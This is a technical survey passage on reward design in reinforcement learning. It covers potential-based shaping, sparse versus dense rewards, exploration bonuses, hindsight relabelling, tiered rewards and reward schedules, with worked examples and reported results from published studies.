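This is because the effect of an agent's first rewards depends on its starting estimates. If all estimates start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, a first attempt at a non-terminal move raises its estimate only if the shaped reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}$. If the estimates in the corridor start at −1, that threshold is −0.1. Bumping into the wall in cell 0 earns −0.073, so the estimate for that move rises and the agent tends to repeat it, which raises the estimate further, to −0.73. The first forward step from cell 0 has a target of −0.9, so the agent rates it below bumping into the wall until better estimates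 spread back from the far end of the corridor.

Adding 1 to the potentials of cells 0 to 3 would solve this. It would lower the reward for every non-terminal move by 0.1, so bumping into the wall would earn −0.173 and its estimate would fall. The drawback is that the goal's potential has to stay at zero, so entering the goal would earn −1 instead of 0.

On a 25-by-25 grid with a perfect potential, Müller and Kudenko found that agents whose estimates started at 0 converged quickly, while those starting at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they used a potential based on the distance to the goal and a success-only reward, only shifting the potential to match the starting estimates led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step, some runs with the matching shift converged very quickly and others did not converge. The shift had made the potentials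 strongly negative, so ending an episode anywhere brought a large positive reward, and some agents kept returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode.

The effect also appeared with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only shifts of 0 and 1 in the reward per step let agents reliably reach the top. The shift of 1, which cancels the task's reward of −1 per step, worked best. In Cart Pole, a balancing task, performance stayed close to zero with any positive shift. With a gamma of 0.99, raising each reward by 1 means lowering the potentials by 100, so dropping the pole would immediately earn about 100. Adding a constant to every reward is the same kind of change, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) treats such a constant as a constant potential and tunes it adaptively.

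Scaling up the potentials doesn't remove the mismatch, and it can mislead the agent early in training. If the designer triples the corridor's potentials, forward steps still earn 0 up to cell 3, but entering the goal earns 1 − 3 = −2, while stepping back from cell 3 earns −0.57. An agent whose estimates start at zero would initially learn to turn back just before the goal. Müller and Kudenko derive limits that prevent this. When success earns 1 and other steps earn 0, the largest and smallest potentials can differ by at most 1.

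Shaping can also penalize small steps towards the goal. If potentials are positive, a move towards the goal earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$, which is about 0.005 when the potential is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A robot whose moves raise the potential by less than this would lose reward for making progress. Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially, which makes the smallest rewarded step the same size everywhere if the potentials are shifted correctly.

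### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this preserves the optimal policies, even if the potential never converges, as long as the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent visits it. The agent then still loses on leaving a state the amount it gained on arriving, so the sum telescopes as before. However, Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because a table of initial values cannot account for later changes to the potential.

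*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses this result to keep refining its potential throughout training. This is more complicated with the many algorithms that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose an agent stores a step from cell 0 to cell 1 in the corridor, and the designer later doubles all the potentials. If the software uses the new potential for cell 1 but the old one for cell 0, the step receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1.62 − 0.729 = 0.729 instead of 0, for no progress that the task would reward. Bahrpeyma explains that such mismatched pairs break the guarantee. Updating both potentials avoids the error, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing, and the theorem does not cover how well that works.

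One published shaping method can change the optimal policy. It learns a potential during training from arbitrary advice, such as a recommendation to move right or down in a grid. This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so shaping can lower the value of some actions more than others. The method's inventors believed that starting the potential at zero would prevent this from doing harm, but Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that bad advice could still leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. Their correction guaranteed that the optimal policy would be preserved, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. They proposed biasing the agent's choice of actions towards the advice early on and gradually phasing the bias out.

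Adamczyk and colleagues avoid the need for outside knowledge by setting the potential to the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant $\eta$. They prove that when the values are stored in a table, learning converges if $\eta$ is between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. The learned value of each action is then its optimal value without shaping, minus $\eta/(1+\eta)$ times the optimal value of the state. The subtracted amount is the same for every action in a state, so shaping doesn't change which action is best.

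They also tested the method on 40 Atari games with DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six. But for each game they reported the best of six values of $\eta$, chosen by average score over five seeds, which makes the gains look larger than a single fixed value would. The best value overall was about 2, but with their gamma of 0.99 the proof covers values only up to about 0.005, so it can't explain the improvement. Bahrpeyma also warns that when a potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the general theorem for changing potentials does not guarantee the same optimal policies in the original task.

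### The same optimum with different results

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments give the most direct evidence of how much learning can vary while the best policy stays the same. They trained PPO agents on 9-by-9 grids where the agent must cross a line through a single opening. The line is a wall in one task and lava, which ends the episode, in the other. The agents saw only a 7-by-7 or a 5-by-5 area. Some received only a success reward, which was higher the sooner they reached the goal. Others also received potential-based shaping, using either the straight-line distance to the goal or the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Each combination had ten seeds and 3 million training steps. The table gives the average final success rate, with the number of runs that never learned in brackets.

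| Reward | Lava, 7-by-7 view | Lava, 5-by-5 view | Wall, 7-by-7 view | Wall, 5-by-5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76% (1) | 71% (2) | 100% (0) | 96% (0) |
| Straight-line potential | 61% (3) | 71% (1) | 97% (0) | 93% (0) |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% (0) | 89% (0) | 98% (0) | 68% (3) |

Shortest-path shaping helped on the lava task because it led agents straight to the opening. The unshaped agents mostly failed because they couldn't find it. Shaping by straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, brought no clear benefit. The researchers registered their main comparisons in advance and measured learning by the area under the success curve. On that measure, the advantage of shortest-path shaping over the success-only reward was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

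Shaping also changed how often agents died during training. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under straight-line shaping, compared with 29% under shortest-path shaping and 23% under the success-only reward. The potentials were negative and the lava's was zero, so agents gained reward immediately by stepping into it. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, an agent that dies collects the same discounted shaping total as one that reaches the goal, so dying is never the better policy, but an agent that has not yet learned to reach the goal has little experience to learn this from.

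The three failures on the wall task are still unexplained. Because the potentials were negative, agents received a small positive reward at every step, even when they stood still. In the failed runs, they collected more undiscounted reward in episodes that timed out than in episodes that reached the goal. The researchers therefore shifted the potential so that standing still gave a negative reward, but two of ten new runs still failed. The researchers suggest that the critic may be unable to learn the adjustment for the potential from such a small view, but they did not test this.

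### Where a difference in robustness could come from

These agents faced new maps in testing, but the maps came from the same generator as the training maps, so the success rates measure learning more than robustness. If a potential-shaped agent coped better or worse than an unshaped one under changed conditions, shaping could not have caused the difference by changing the goal. The potentials also could not directly affect the agent's behavior during the test, because a frozen policy acts without receiving rewards. A few explanations remain, and more than one may apply.

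One possibility is that the task has several optimal policies and the agents learned different ones, like the two routes past the pit. Potential-based shaping keeps these policies optimal, but it can influence which one an agent finds first and then sticks with.

A shaped agent may also appear more robust because the sparse-reward agent has not finished learning. An agent that succeeds 93% of the time in training will probably score higher in a slightly altered environment than one that succeeds 76% of the time, because it is better at the task. More training might close that gap, in which case shaping would have saved time without making the agent more robust.

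The agents may also differ in states they rarely saw. An optimal policy has to act well in every state, but an agent's training return depends only on the states it reaches. In other states, a network's behaviour depends on what it learned from the ones it visited, and shaping changes which ones it visits. Early in training, the agents with straight-line shaping fell into lava more than twice as often as the unshaped ones, so they had more experience of its edge. That could have made them more careful there if something later pushed them off course, or it could have left them with worse habits. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test for either effect.

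## How does reward density affect exploration?

An agent can't learn from a sparse reward until it has received it. If a Q-learning agent's value estimates all start at zero, they stay at zero until it receives a reward. Policy gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy in the direction that most increases the expected return. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a formula for this direction that weights each adjustment by the value of the action it favours. If the agent has never reached the goal, every value it has observed is zero, so the adjustment is also zero.

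The agent depends on chance until it first reaches the goal. Suppose the goal of the corridor from the previous section is $n$ steps away and the agent steps forward or back at random. If a wrong step only moves it back one cell, it reaches the goal after $n(n+1)$ steps on average. If a wrong step ends the episode, its chance of reaching the goal in each episode is $2^{-n}$, because every step has to be right. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) uses this second version to illustrate the problem of exploring with sparse rewards.

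| Steps to the goal | Average steps to first success, if mistakes cost one cell | Average episodes to first success, if mistakes end the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 420 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 1,640 | about 1.1 trillion |

A tight time limit is just as harsh, since an agent with exactly $n$ steps can't afford to take one back.

An agent would learn the harsh corridor slowly even if it could calculate the effect of every adjustment exactly. If it steps forward with probability $p$ in each cell, it succeeds with probability $p^n$, which rises with $p$ at a rate of $np^{n-1}$. For 20 steps, that rate is about 0.00004 when $p$ is 0.5 and 2.7 when $p$ is 0.9, so learning barely moves at first and then speeds up. *MADE* (2021) notes that in such a chain the number of updates a plain policy gradient needs grows exponentially, even with exact gradients.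 Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove more generally that the gradient shrinks to zero as rewards become sparser.

With a dense reward, the agent doesn't have to wait for useful feedback, as the shaped corridor showed. Bahrpeyma traces this explanation to Laud and DeJong, who in 2003 described shaping as shortening the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. At the first cell of the five-cell corridor, shaping shortens that horizon from four decisions to one.

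The reward has to be informative as well as frequent. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) calls a reward "potentially sparse" if some potential would improve the results of an agent that looks only one step ahead. The distance reward in the first section's grid is potentially sparse because it can lead such an agent into the dead end, while a good potential would lead it through the gap.

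### Few good actions or a late reward

The long corridor is difficult because few sequences of moves earn any reward and the reward comes late. Vastola and Rajan call these problems spatial and temporal sparsity, and built a model that can vary them separately and is simple enough to solve mathematically. An agent chooses a series of velocities in a $D$-dimensional space, and these add up to its final position. It receives a small penalty for effort and a reward that is close to zero unless it finishes near the target. It explores by adding random noise of a fixed size to its velocities, and learns using REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method.

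In the simplest version the target never moves, and the agent has to shift its average endpoint, which starts at a distance $d$ from it. Let $\beta$ be the effective precision the task demands, which is high when the target is small and the agent's noise is too. If the effort penalty is negligible and $d$ is large, the learning time is approximately

$$t \approx C\,\frac{1}{\beta^{2}}\left(\frac{2\pi}{\beta}\right)^{D/2}\frac{e^{\beta d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

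where $C$ depends on the learning rate and the size of the reward. With $\beta = 1$, starting 4 units away instead of 3 multiplies the time by $e^{3.5} \times 9/16$, or about 19. (Their exact formula gives about 16 for the time to get within one unit of the target.) The exponential arises because a distant agent so rarely finishes near the target that its updates are tiny.

Learning time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $D$, because each dimension adds another direction in which to miss and the typical squared distance from the target grows in proportion to $D$. In simulations with 500 seeds, the number of time steps did not affect how long agents took to learn to reach the target. The late reward did add a second phase of learning. Agents first learned to hit the target by a crooked path and later straightened it to save effort, but this refinement also converged quickly.

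This result differs from the corridor, where the chance of success collapsed as the number of steps grew. In Vastola and Rajan's model, only the sum of the moves matters, so a good step can make up for an earlier bad one. In the harsh corridor a single mistake is fatal, so every extra step reduces the share of move sequences that succeed. A longer task is therefore harder to explore when each step is another chance to fail, but not in every case.

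The model omits much of what makes ordinary reinforcement learning difficult. The agent chooses all its moves before seeing their effects, each time step has its own parameters, and the policy is linear. The equations also describe average updates and leave out the randomness of individual runs. Vastola and Rajan do not claim that the model explains sparse rewards in all environments.

One way around the exponential slowdown is to adjust the noise during training so that the agent's exploration matches its remaining distance from the target. The learning time then grows with the cube of the distance, though it still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

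A curriculum can also arise without anyone planning it. In a fuller version of the model, the target's position depends on features that the agent observes and that change between episodes. The agent has more to learn, but it learns faster if the features vary enough. Its weights first move away from their correct values, which scatters its endpoints more widely and produces more hits. Vastola and Rajan call this an implicit curriculum, and it makes the slowdown polynomial instead of exponential. Varied training conditions are also commonly used to prepare agents for change, so sparse rewards may be less of a handicap when agents are trained for robustness. The model does not include a test under changed conditions.

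### Searching less and seeing less

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied how much shaping can reduce the exploration an agent needs. They gave UCBVI, an algorithm that favours actions it has seldom tried, rough estimates of each state's value. Their version uses these estimates to scale its exploration bonuses and to cap the values it calculates for each state. Each cap is the estimate multiplied by a known factor, and they assume that the true value never exceeds it.

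Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 0.7, and the caps show that nothing to the right can be worth more than 0.5. After a few visits the agent stops turning right, so it also stops visiting any state it can reach only that way. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and good shaping rules out half the maze.

Regret is the total return lost during training compared with the best policy. In one analysis of reward shaping, the main term of the upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of states that shaping has not ruled out. Ruling out three quarters of the states would therefore halve that term. The proof covers a table-based algorithm that builds shaping into its bonuses and caps, so it does not show that adding a distance reward to PPO would reduce regret as much.

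In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, shaping reduced exploration more when there was more of the environment to rule out. The reduction was large in a corridor with two arms and the goal at the end of one, and small in a single corridor, where all exploration already led the same way. They produced the value estimates used for shaping by randomly distorting the correct values. Modest distortions did little harm, but large ones slowed learning considerably in the corridors, which offered few other routes.

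Shaping shortens training only because the agent skips parts of the environment. In the two-armed corridor, a shaped agent gains little experience of the wrong arm, which doesn't hurt its performance during training. If a test started the agent in that arm, its frozen policy would be based on little relevant experience.

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this kind of experience matters. Their agents trained on an open five-by-five grid, always starting in one corner with the goal in an adjacent corner. In the test, they started from a different corner. One group used Q-learning with occasional random moves, and the other added a bonus for seldom-tried actions when choosing what to do. Both groups soon performed perfectly in training. In the test, the agents with the bonus reliably found the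 best route, while the others did worse and varied widely over 100 runs. Each agent stored its estimates in a table, so the difference could not come from how a neural network represents the grid. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed the dynamics instead of the starting point.

This is good evidence that state coverage, the range of situations an agent visits in training, can affect robustness. It does not show that sparse rewards produce broad coverage, because both groups received the same reward (−0.04 for every step except the one that reached the goal) and one group still learned little about the rest of the grid. An agent that finds a short route early will mostly repeat it, however sparse its reward. Coverage therefore depends on both the reward and the exploration method, and shaping could even widen it when an unguided agent would never leave its starting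 area.

Wider coverage does not always help, either. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) found that exploring more of the training environments could improve generalisation but could also make an agent's value estimates less accurate. The best results came from increasing coverage while keeping those errors low, mostly in tasks where the agent has to reach a particular state. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that in larger tasks, better exploration also improves training performance, which can raise test scores by itself. A later section covers whether narrower exploration also leaves less variety among the finished policies.

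### When the goal is behind a wall

Shaping can also keep agents from finding the only route to the goal. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to cross a maze in at most 50 steps, rewarding them at the end of each episode according to their distance from the goal. The agents consistently settled in a corridor at the top of the maze that brought them near the goal, and none of five runs reached it. Reaching the goal would still have earned the most reward, but to get there the agents first had to move further away, and each small step in that direction lowered their reward.

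A sparse reward does not create this trap, but it gave the agents little guidance. They rarely found the goal with a curiosity bonus and never found it with a second, related bonus.

Trott and colleagues solved the maze by running two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. A failed attempt's reward is its distance from the other attempt's endpoint minus its distance from the goal, capped at zero. For example, an attempt that ends 5 units from the goal receives −1 if the two endpoints are 4 units apart, and 0 if they are 6 units apart. The algorithm usually ignores the attempt that ended closer to the goal, unless it succeeded. This discourages the agent from returning to a dead end where it often ends up, and all five runs reached the goal. As the agent improves, the reward turns into the sparse one. The method requires the ability to restart the environment from a chosen state.

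### Learning from failed attempts

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known case of sparse rewards beating dense ones. Its method, hindsight relabelling, treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Suppose a robot tries to push a box to one spot on a table, but the box ends up at another. The software stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the box's final position as the goal. The second copy contains a success, so the agent learns how to move a box to that position. Because the policy receives the goal as an input, practice with many accidental goals can teach it to reach the intended ones.

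Relabelling works only if changing the goal does not change how the environment behaves, and if the algorithm can learn from stored steps that a different policy produced. The first test was a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target pattern, receiving −1 at each step until it succeeds. DQN alone solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits, and adding relabelling raised the limit to 50. Seeking out new patterns would not have been enough at that length, because there are about $10^{15}$ possible patterns.

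Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box, using five random seeds per task. Their base algorithm, DDPG, learns continuous movements from stored steps. When rewarded only for success, DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states brought some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling instead of the bonus, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

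Hindsight Experience Replay replaced the success-only reward with one based on the object's distance to the goal, and DDPG failed on every task, with or without relabelling. The experiments tried several formulas, including a reward for progress towards the goal, and also rescaled the distances and encouraged the gripper to approach the object. The paper suggests that the distance rewards failed partly because they differed greatly from the measure of success, which was whether the object finished within a set radius of the goal. It also suggests that the rewards held agents back by penalising clumsy pushes, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all.

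The distance formulas replaced the task's reward instead of being added to it, and none was exactly potential-based at the discount factor used, so the result does not show that shaping fails in general. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up on a wider set of robot tasks, found that relabelling still worked best with sparse rewards but could also learn from dense ones. The paper's explanation is that sparse rewards work better because a critic can learn their values more easily, and because dense rewards bias the policy towards one strategy. Without relabelling, DDPG usually learned more easily from dense rewards. The better reward therefore depended on whether the algorithm had another way of learning from failure.

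The 2017 experiments also tested robustness on a small scale. The pick-and-place policy, trained with the sparse reward, succeeded in only two of five trials on a real robot because it was sensitive to small errors in the box's estimated position. After retraining with random errors of about a centimetre in its observations, it succeeded in all five. The reward was sparse both times, so the improvement came from adding these errors during training.

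Relabelling can also struggle with exploration because it only teaches an agent about outcomes the agent has already produced. In Trott and colleagues' maze, relabelling reached the goal in one run out of five, presumably because practice at reaching nearby places did not transfer to the far side. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that methods that simply imitate relabelled attempts also ignore the evidence that those actions failed to reach the original goal.

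Later work has extended the idea. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to robots that follow written instructions. The method identifies which other tasks a failed attempt accomplished and trains the robot on those. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), agents received no rewards, only an observation of the state they had to reach. They learned to estimate which actions lead to which states, and always aimed for that state. They developed useful skills before any attempt had succeeded, and the method beat dense-reward alternatives on tasks such as picking objects from a bin and inserting a peg.

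An existing model can also guide an agent's training. In *Refined Policy Distillation*, Jülg, Burgard and Walter (2025) trained agents with PPO while encouraging them to act like a large pretrained robot model. The agents outperformed the model with both sparse and dense rewards, although the model hardly ever succeeded on some tasks.

### Paying the agent to explore

A designer who doesn't know where the goal is can reward the agent for exploring. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes the total reward as the task's own reward plus a weighted bonus:

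$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w\,r_{\text{bonus}}$$

Some bonuses depend on how badly the agent predicted what would happen, and others on whether it has already visited a state during the episode. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to a state, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. In the corridor, this bonus would draw an agent towards the far end without using any information about the goal.

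Like other added rewards, an exploration bonus can change which behaviour earns the most. Cho and Tran warn that a large or unstable bonus can overwhelm the reward for finishing the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends bonuses that fade to zero as the agent comes to understand its environment. Cho and Tran instead give the bonuses to separate exploratory policies and use the task rewards those policies earn to improve the main policy. Paolo's method, in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022), alternates between searching for new kinds of behaviour, regardless of reward, and improving any that earn a reward.

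An agent can also collect a bonus without learning anything useful. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At startup, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which switches off a display of random digits and colours, or keep the display and never find out. Under one standard count-based bonus, every policy that maximises the bonus over 64 steps or more keeps the display. Rewards for surprising observations lead to the same choice. Certain rewards for learning about the environment avoid the problem when the number of possible environments is finite.

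Bonuses also take longer to work in large environments, because an agent that doesn't know where the reward is may have to search everywhere. *SLOPE* (2026) compared shaping that encourages exploration in general with shaping that follows progress on the task. General exploration shaping did reasonably well on simple robot tasks but fell far behind on more complex ones. Time spent in irrelevant places is wasted if only the training task matters, but in Jiang and colleagues' grid, experience of places that task never required helped agents when they began from a new starting point.

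## What happens when rewards come in tiers or change during training?

A designer who ranks states from worst to best still has to decide how much reward to give each rank. The milestone rewards of 0.2 and 1 in the first section's grid were guesses. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) derived a rule for how far apart the ranks' rewards must be.

The analysis begins with tasks in which every state is a goal, an obstacle or background, and reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the episode. If nothing is random, policies are easy to rank. Reaching a goal is better than hitting an obstacle, and it is better to reach a goal sooner or hit an obstacle later. Randomness makes ranking harder. For example, it is not obvious whether a 5% higher chance of reaching the goal justifies an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle.

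Zhou and colleagues leave such cases undecided. Let $g_i$ and $o_i$ be the probabilities that a policy reaches a goal or an obstacle at exactly step $i$. Policy A dominates policy B if, for every time $t$,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t} g_i^A \ge \sum_{i=0}^{t} g_i^B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{t} o_i^A \le \sum_{i=0}^{t} o_i^B$$

and the two policies differ somewhere. At every moment, A is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle. This is a partial ordering, because many pairs of policies remain unranked. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it.

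### How far apart the tiers must be

A reward that ranks goals above background states and background states above obstacles can still fail. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 such rewards at random for a small grid containing a goal and a lava square, and 90.5% of them produced dominated policies. One reward that fails gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for each background state and 0 for the goal. With a gamma of 0.9, wandering forever returns −0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = −9, so the agent loses less by stepping into the lava to end the episode.

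The following condition rules this out:

$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

The middle term is the return from wandering forever. Rewards of −2 for lava, −0.1 for background and 0 for the goal satisfy the condition, since −2 < −1 < 0. The two rewards value some possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Lava −1, background −0.9, goal 0 | Lava −2, background −0.1, goal 0 |
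|---|---|---|
| Goal after 4 steps | −3.10 | −0.34 |
| Goal after 8 steps | −5.13 | −0.57 |
| Wandering forever | −9.00 | −1.00 |
| Lava after 8 steps | −5.56 | −1.43 |
| Lava after 1 step | −1.80 | −1.90 |

Immediate death is the best of the five outcomes under the failing reward. The column lists the outcomes from best to worst under the tiered reward.

The proof that a Tiered Reward always leads to a Pareto-optimal policy relies on this order. If the condition holds, a goal is worth less the later it comes, and an obstacle carries a smaller penalty the later it comes. A policy that dominated the one with the highest return would reach goals sooner or obstacles later, so its return would be higher still, which is a contradiction.

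With more than three tiers, Zhou and colleagues require all rewards to be zero or negative and each tier to satisfy $r_i < r_{i+1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, four tiers could have rewards of 0, −0.1, −1.1 and −11.1. One step in a lower tier then carries a larger penalty than staying in the current tier forever, so the agent moves up when it can and avoids falling back. The formal guarantee is weaker than this. It rules out any other policy that visits the worst tier less and every other tier at least as much, but it does not rank the better tiers against each other.

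### What the guarantee leaves open

The ratchet can hold an agent in a dead end if the designer ranks states badly. In the five-by-five grid with the wall, the designer might make the goal worth 0, squares up to three steps from it −0.1, and all other squares −1.1. The steps are counted as if the wall weren't there, so the dead-end corner beside it falls in the middle tier. An agent in that corner gets a return of −1 if it stays forever and −2.96 if it walks back through the gap to the goal, so its best policy is to stay.

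Training from the usual starting square might never reveal this problem, because from there the shortest route to the goal has a higher return (−4.66) than the dead end (−5.10). Starting the agent in the corner would reveal it. Ranking states by whether the agent has passed the gap avoids the problem, since the agent never has to undo that progress.

Neither route past the pit Pareto-dominates the other on the dry floor used in training, so a Tiered Reward may produce either one. On the wet floor, the safe route dominates.

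Zhou and colleagues call their reward structure environment-independent because the condition on the rewards does not depend on the transition probabilities. A designer could therefore retrain the agent on the wet floor with the same reward values and get a policy that is Pareto-optimal there. Without retraining, the old policy is not guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal after the floor changes.

### How quickly agents learn from tiers

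The experiments in *Tiered Reward* measure learning speed. Zhou and colleagues compared tiered rewards with two alternatives. The first gives −1 per step and +1 at the goal, and the second adds potential-based shaping to the first, using the tier rewards as potentials. In one grid, an agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and its moves are random 20% of the time. Over 30 seeds, Q-learning agents in this grid learned fastest from the tiered rewards.

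Shaping did far worse than even the plain step penalty when the agents' value estimates started at zero. This is the mismatch between potentials and starting estimates that Müller and Kudenko described. Moves within a tier earned a positive shaping reward, so the agents had less reason to try new actions. When all estimates started at 100,000, which pushes every agent to explore, tiered rewards still performed best.

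PPO agents that learned from images also did best with tiered rewards on three navigation tasks. Zhou and colleagues scored all the agents by the environments' original success reward. The advantage was least clear in FourRooms, a map divided by walls into four parts, where results varied widely between seeds and agents trained with shaped rewards led at first.

Adding tiers usually sped up learning, but in FourRooms five tiers worked best and seven or nine did worse. Zhou and colleagues suspect a numerical problem, because rescaling the rewards to between −1 and 0 makes the rewards for the best tiers nearly equal. However, they had set gamma to 0.5 to reduce this effect, and the second-best of nine tiers still had a reward of about −0.004. Another possible cause is that they ranked squares by distance to the goal, ignoring walls. With finer tiers, more of the necessary detours around walls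 count as moves to a lower tier.

None of these agents faced a changed environment, so the experiments leave open whether tiers affect robustness.

### Starting sparse and adding guidance later

A designer can also change the reward during training. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents with four reward schedules: sparse throughout, dense throughout, sparse then dense, and dense then sparse. They tried three switching times for each schedule that changed and ran at least six trials per condition.

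Park and colleagues took inspiration from how toddlers explore freely before pursuing particular goals. They also cite Edward Tolman's maze experiments, in which rats that first explored without reward did better, once rewards began, than rats rewarded from the start. They compare the rats rewarded from the start to agents with dense rewards. But those rats received a reward only on reaching the goal, which is a sparse reward, so the experiment supports free exploration more than it supports this schedule.

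The tasks included landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), moving a cart so the tip of its pole reaches a target (CartPole-Reacher), reaching a target with a simulated UR5 robot arm, and finding goals in two Minecraft mazes. The table shows average scores, with the three switching times ordered from earliest to latest.

| Task | Sparse | Dense | Sparse to dense | Dense to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
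| LunarLander | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7 / 63.4 / 168.9 | 140.8 / 130.6 / 142.4 |
| CartPole-Reacher | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 / 14.6 / 5.3 | 1.6 / 0.4 / 1.0 |
| UR5 arm | 0 | 64.2 | 65.5 / 65.7 / 94.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Cross maze, goal 1 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 69.7 / 77.2 / 75.4 | 55.7 / 57.3 / 52.0 |
| Cross maze, goal 2 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 63.6 / 62.9 / 57.6 | 55.2 / 57.3 / 54.5 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0 / 21.9 / 25.8 | 16.1 / 17.2 / 17.6 |

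The best sparse-to-dense schedule beat both constant rewards on every task shown, but it was picked from three schedules, while each constant reward had only one version. Taking the best of three equally good methods raises the expected result by about 0.85 standard errors. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over six runs, that increase is about 8 points on LunarLander, where the best schedule led the sparse reward by 26. On the UR5 arm, the increase is about 5 points and the lead over the dense reward was 30, so selection can't explain most of that lead.

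A designer who doesn't know when to switch should expect lower scores. Averaged over the three switching times, sparse-to-dense scored 124 on LunarLander, worse than either constant reward, and 75 on the UR5 arm, still better than both. The middle switching time on LunarLander had a spread of 161 points, which suggests that at least one run failed badly.

The best time to switch also varied between tasks. Park and colleagues put it within the first third of training, but on LunarLander it came at 40%. On the UR5 arm, the latest switch they tried, at 12%, did best, so a later one might have done better. In an additional navigation task with randomly placed objects, agents succeeded 57% of the time with an early switch, 78% with a middle one and never with a late one. In a warehouse task, the late switch did best and the early one could leave agents unable to deliver shelves. *Unveiling the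 Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that the team has no automatic method for choosing the time.

The labels "sparse" and "dense" also cover different kinds of reward. LunarLander's sparse condition used the environment's default reward, which already gives points for descending, landing gently and touching the ground with each leg, so the comparison is between a dense reward and a denser one. In a navigation task built on the video game Doom, the dense condition added 5 points when the agent came within 100 units of the right object, which resembles a milestone more than continuous guidance.

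It is also unclear what the agents gained from the sparse phase. On the UR5 arm, agents that trained only with the sparse reward scored zero, so the successful agents probably learned little about reaching the target in their first 3,000 episodes. Those episodes may instead have provided varied experience to learn from later, since the algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), stores past steps and reuses them.

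In the playroom maze, agents that started with sparse rewards took more varied paths than agents that had dense rewards throughout, which fits this explanation. In another experiment, encouraging more random actions during the sparse phase improved results. Park and colleagues did not report doing this with the dense-reward agents, so the benefit might come from extra exploration rather than from withholding guidance.

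### New walls and a new goal

In two of the environments, Park and colleagues tested agents under conditions they had not met in training. In the Doom task, agents trained with three wall textures and were tested with three new ones. In the cross-shaped Minecraft maze, agents trained on two of the three goals and had to find the third in evaluation. The sparse-to-dense agents did best in both tests, based on the reported learning curves.

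However, these agents also did best with the familiar textures and goals. The study does not report how much each agent's performance fell when conditions changed, so their advantage on new walls may just be the one they already had in training.

The maze scores in the table don't settle this, because they don't separate trained goals from new ones. The reported spreads of 0.03 to 0.08 are probably fractions, meaning 3 to 8 percentage points. If so, the best schedule's lead of about 6 points on goal 2 is no larger than the variation between runs.

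The changes were also fairly limited, since new textures and a new goal alter what the agent sees and where it has to go, but not the effects of its actions.

### Are flat minima evidence of robustness?

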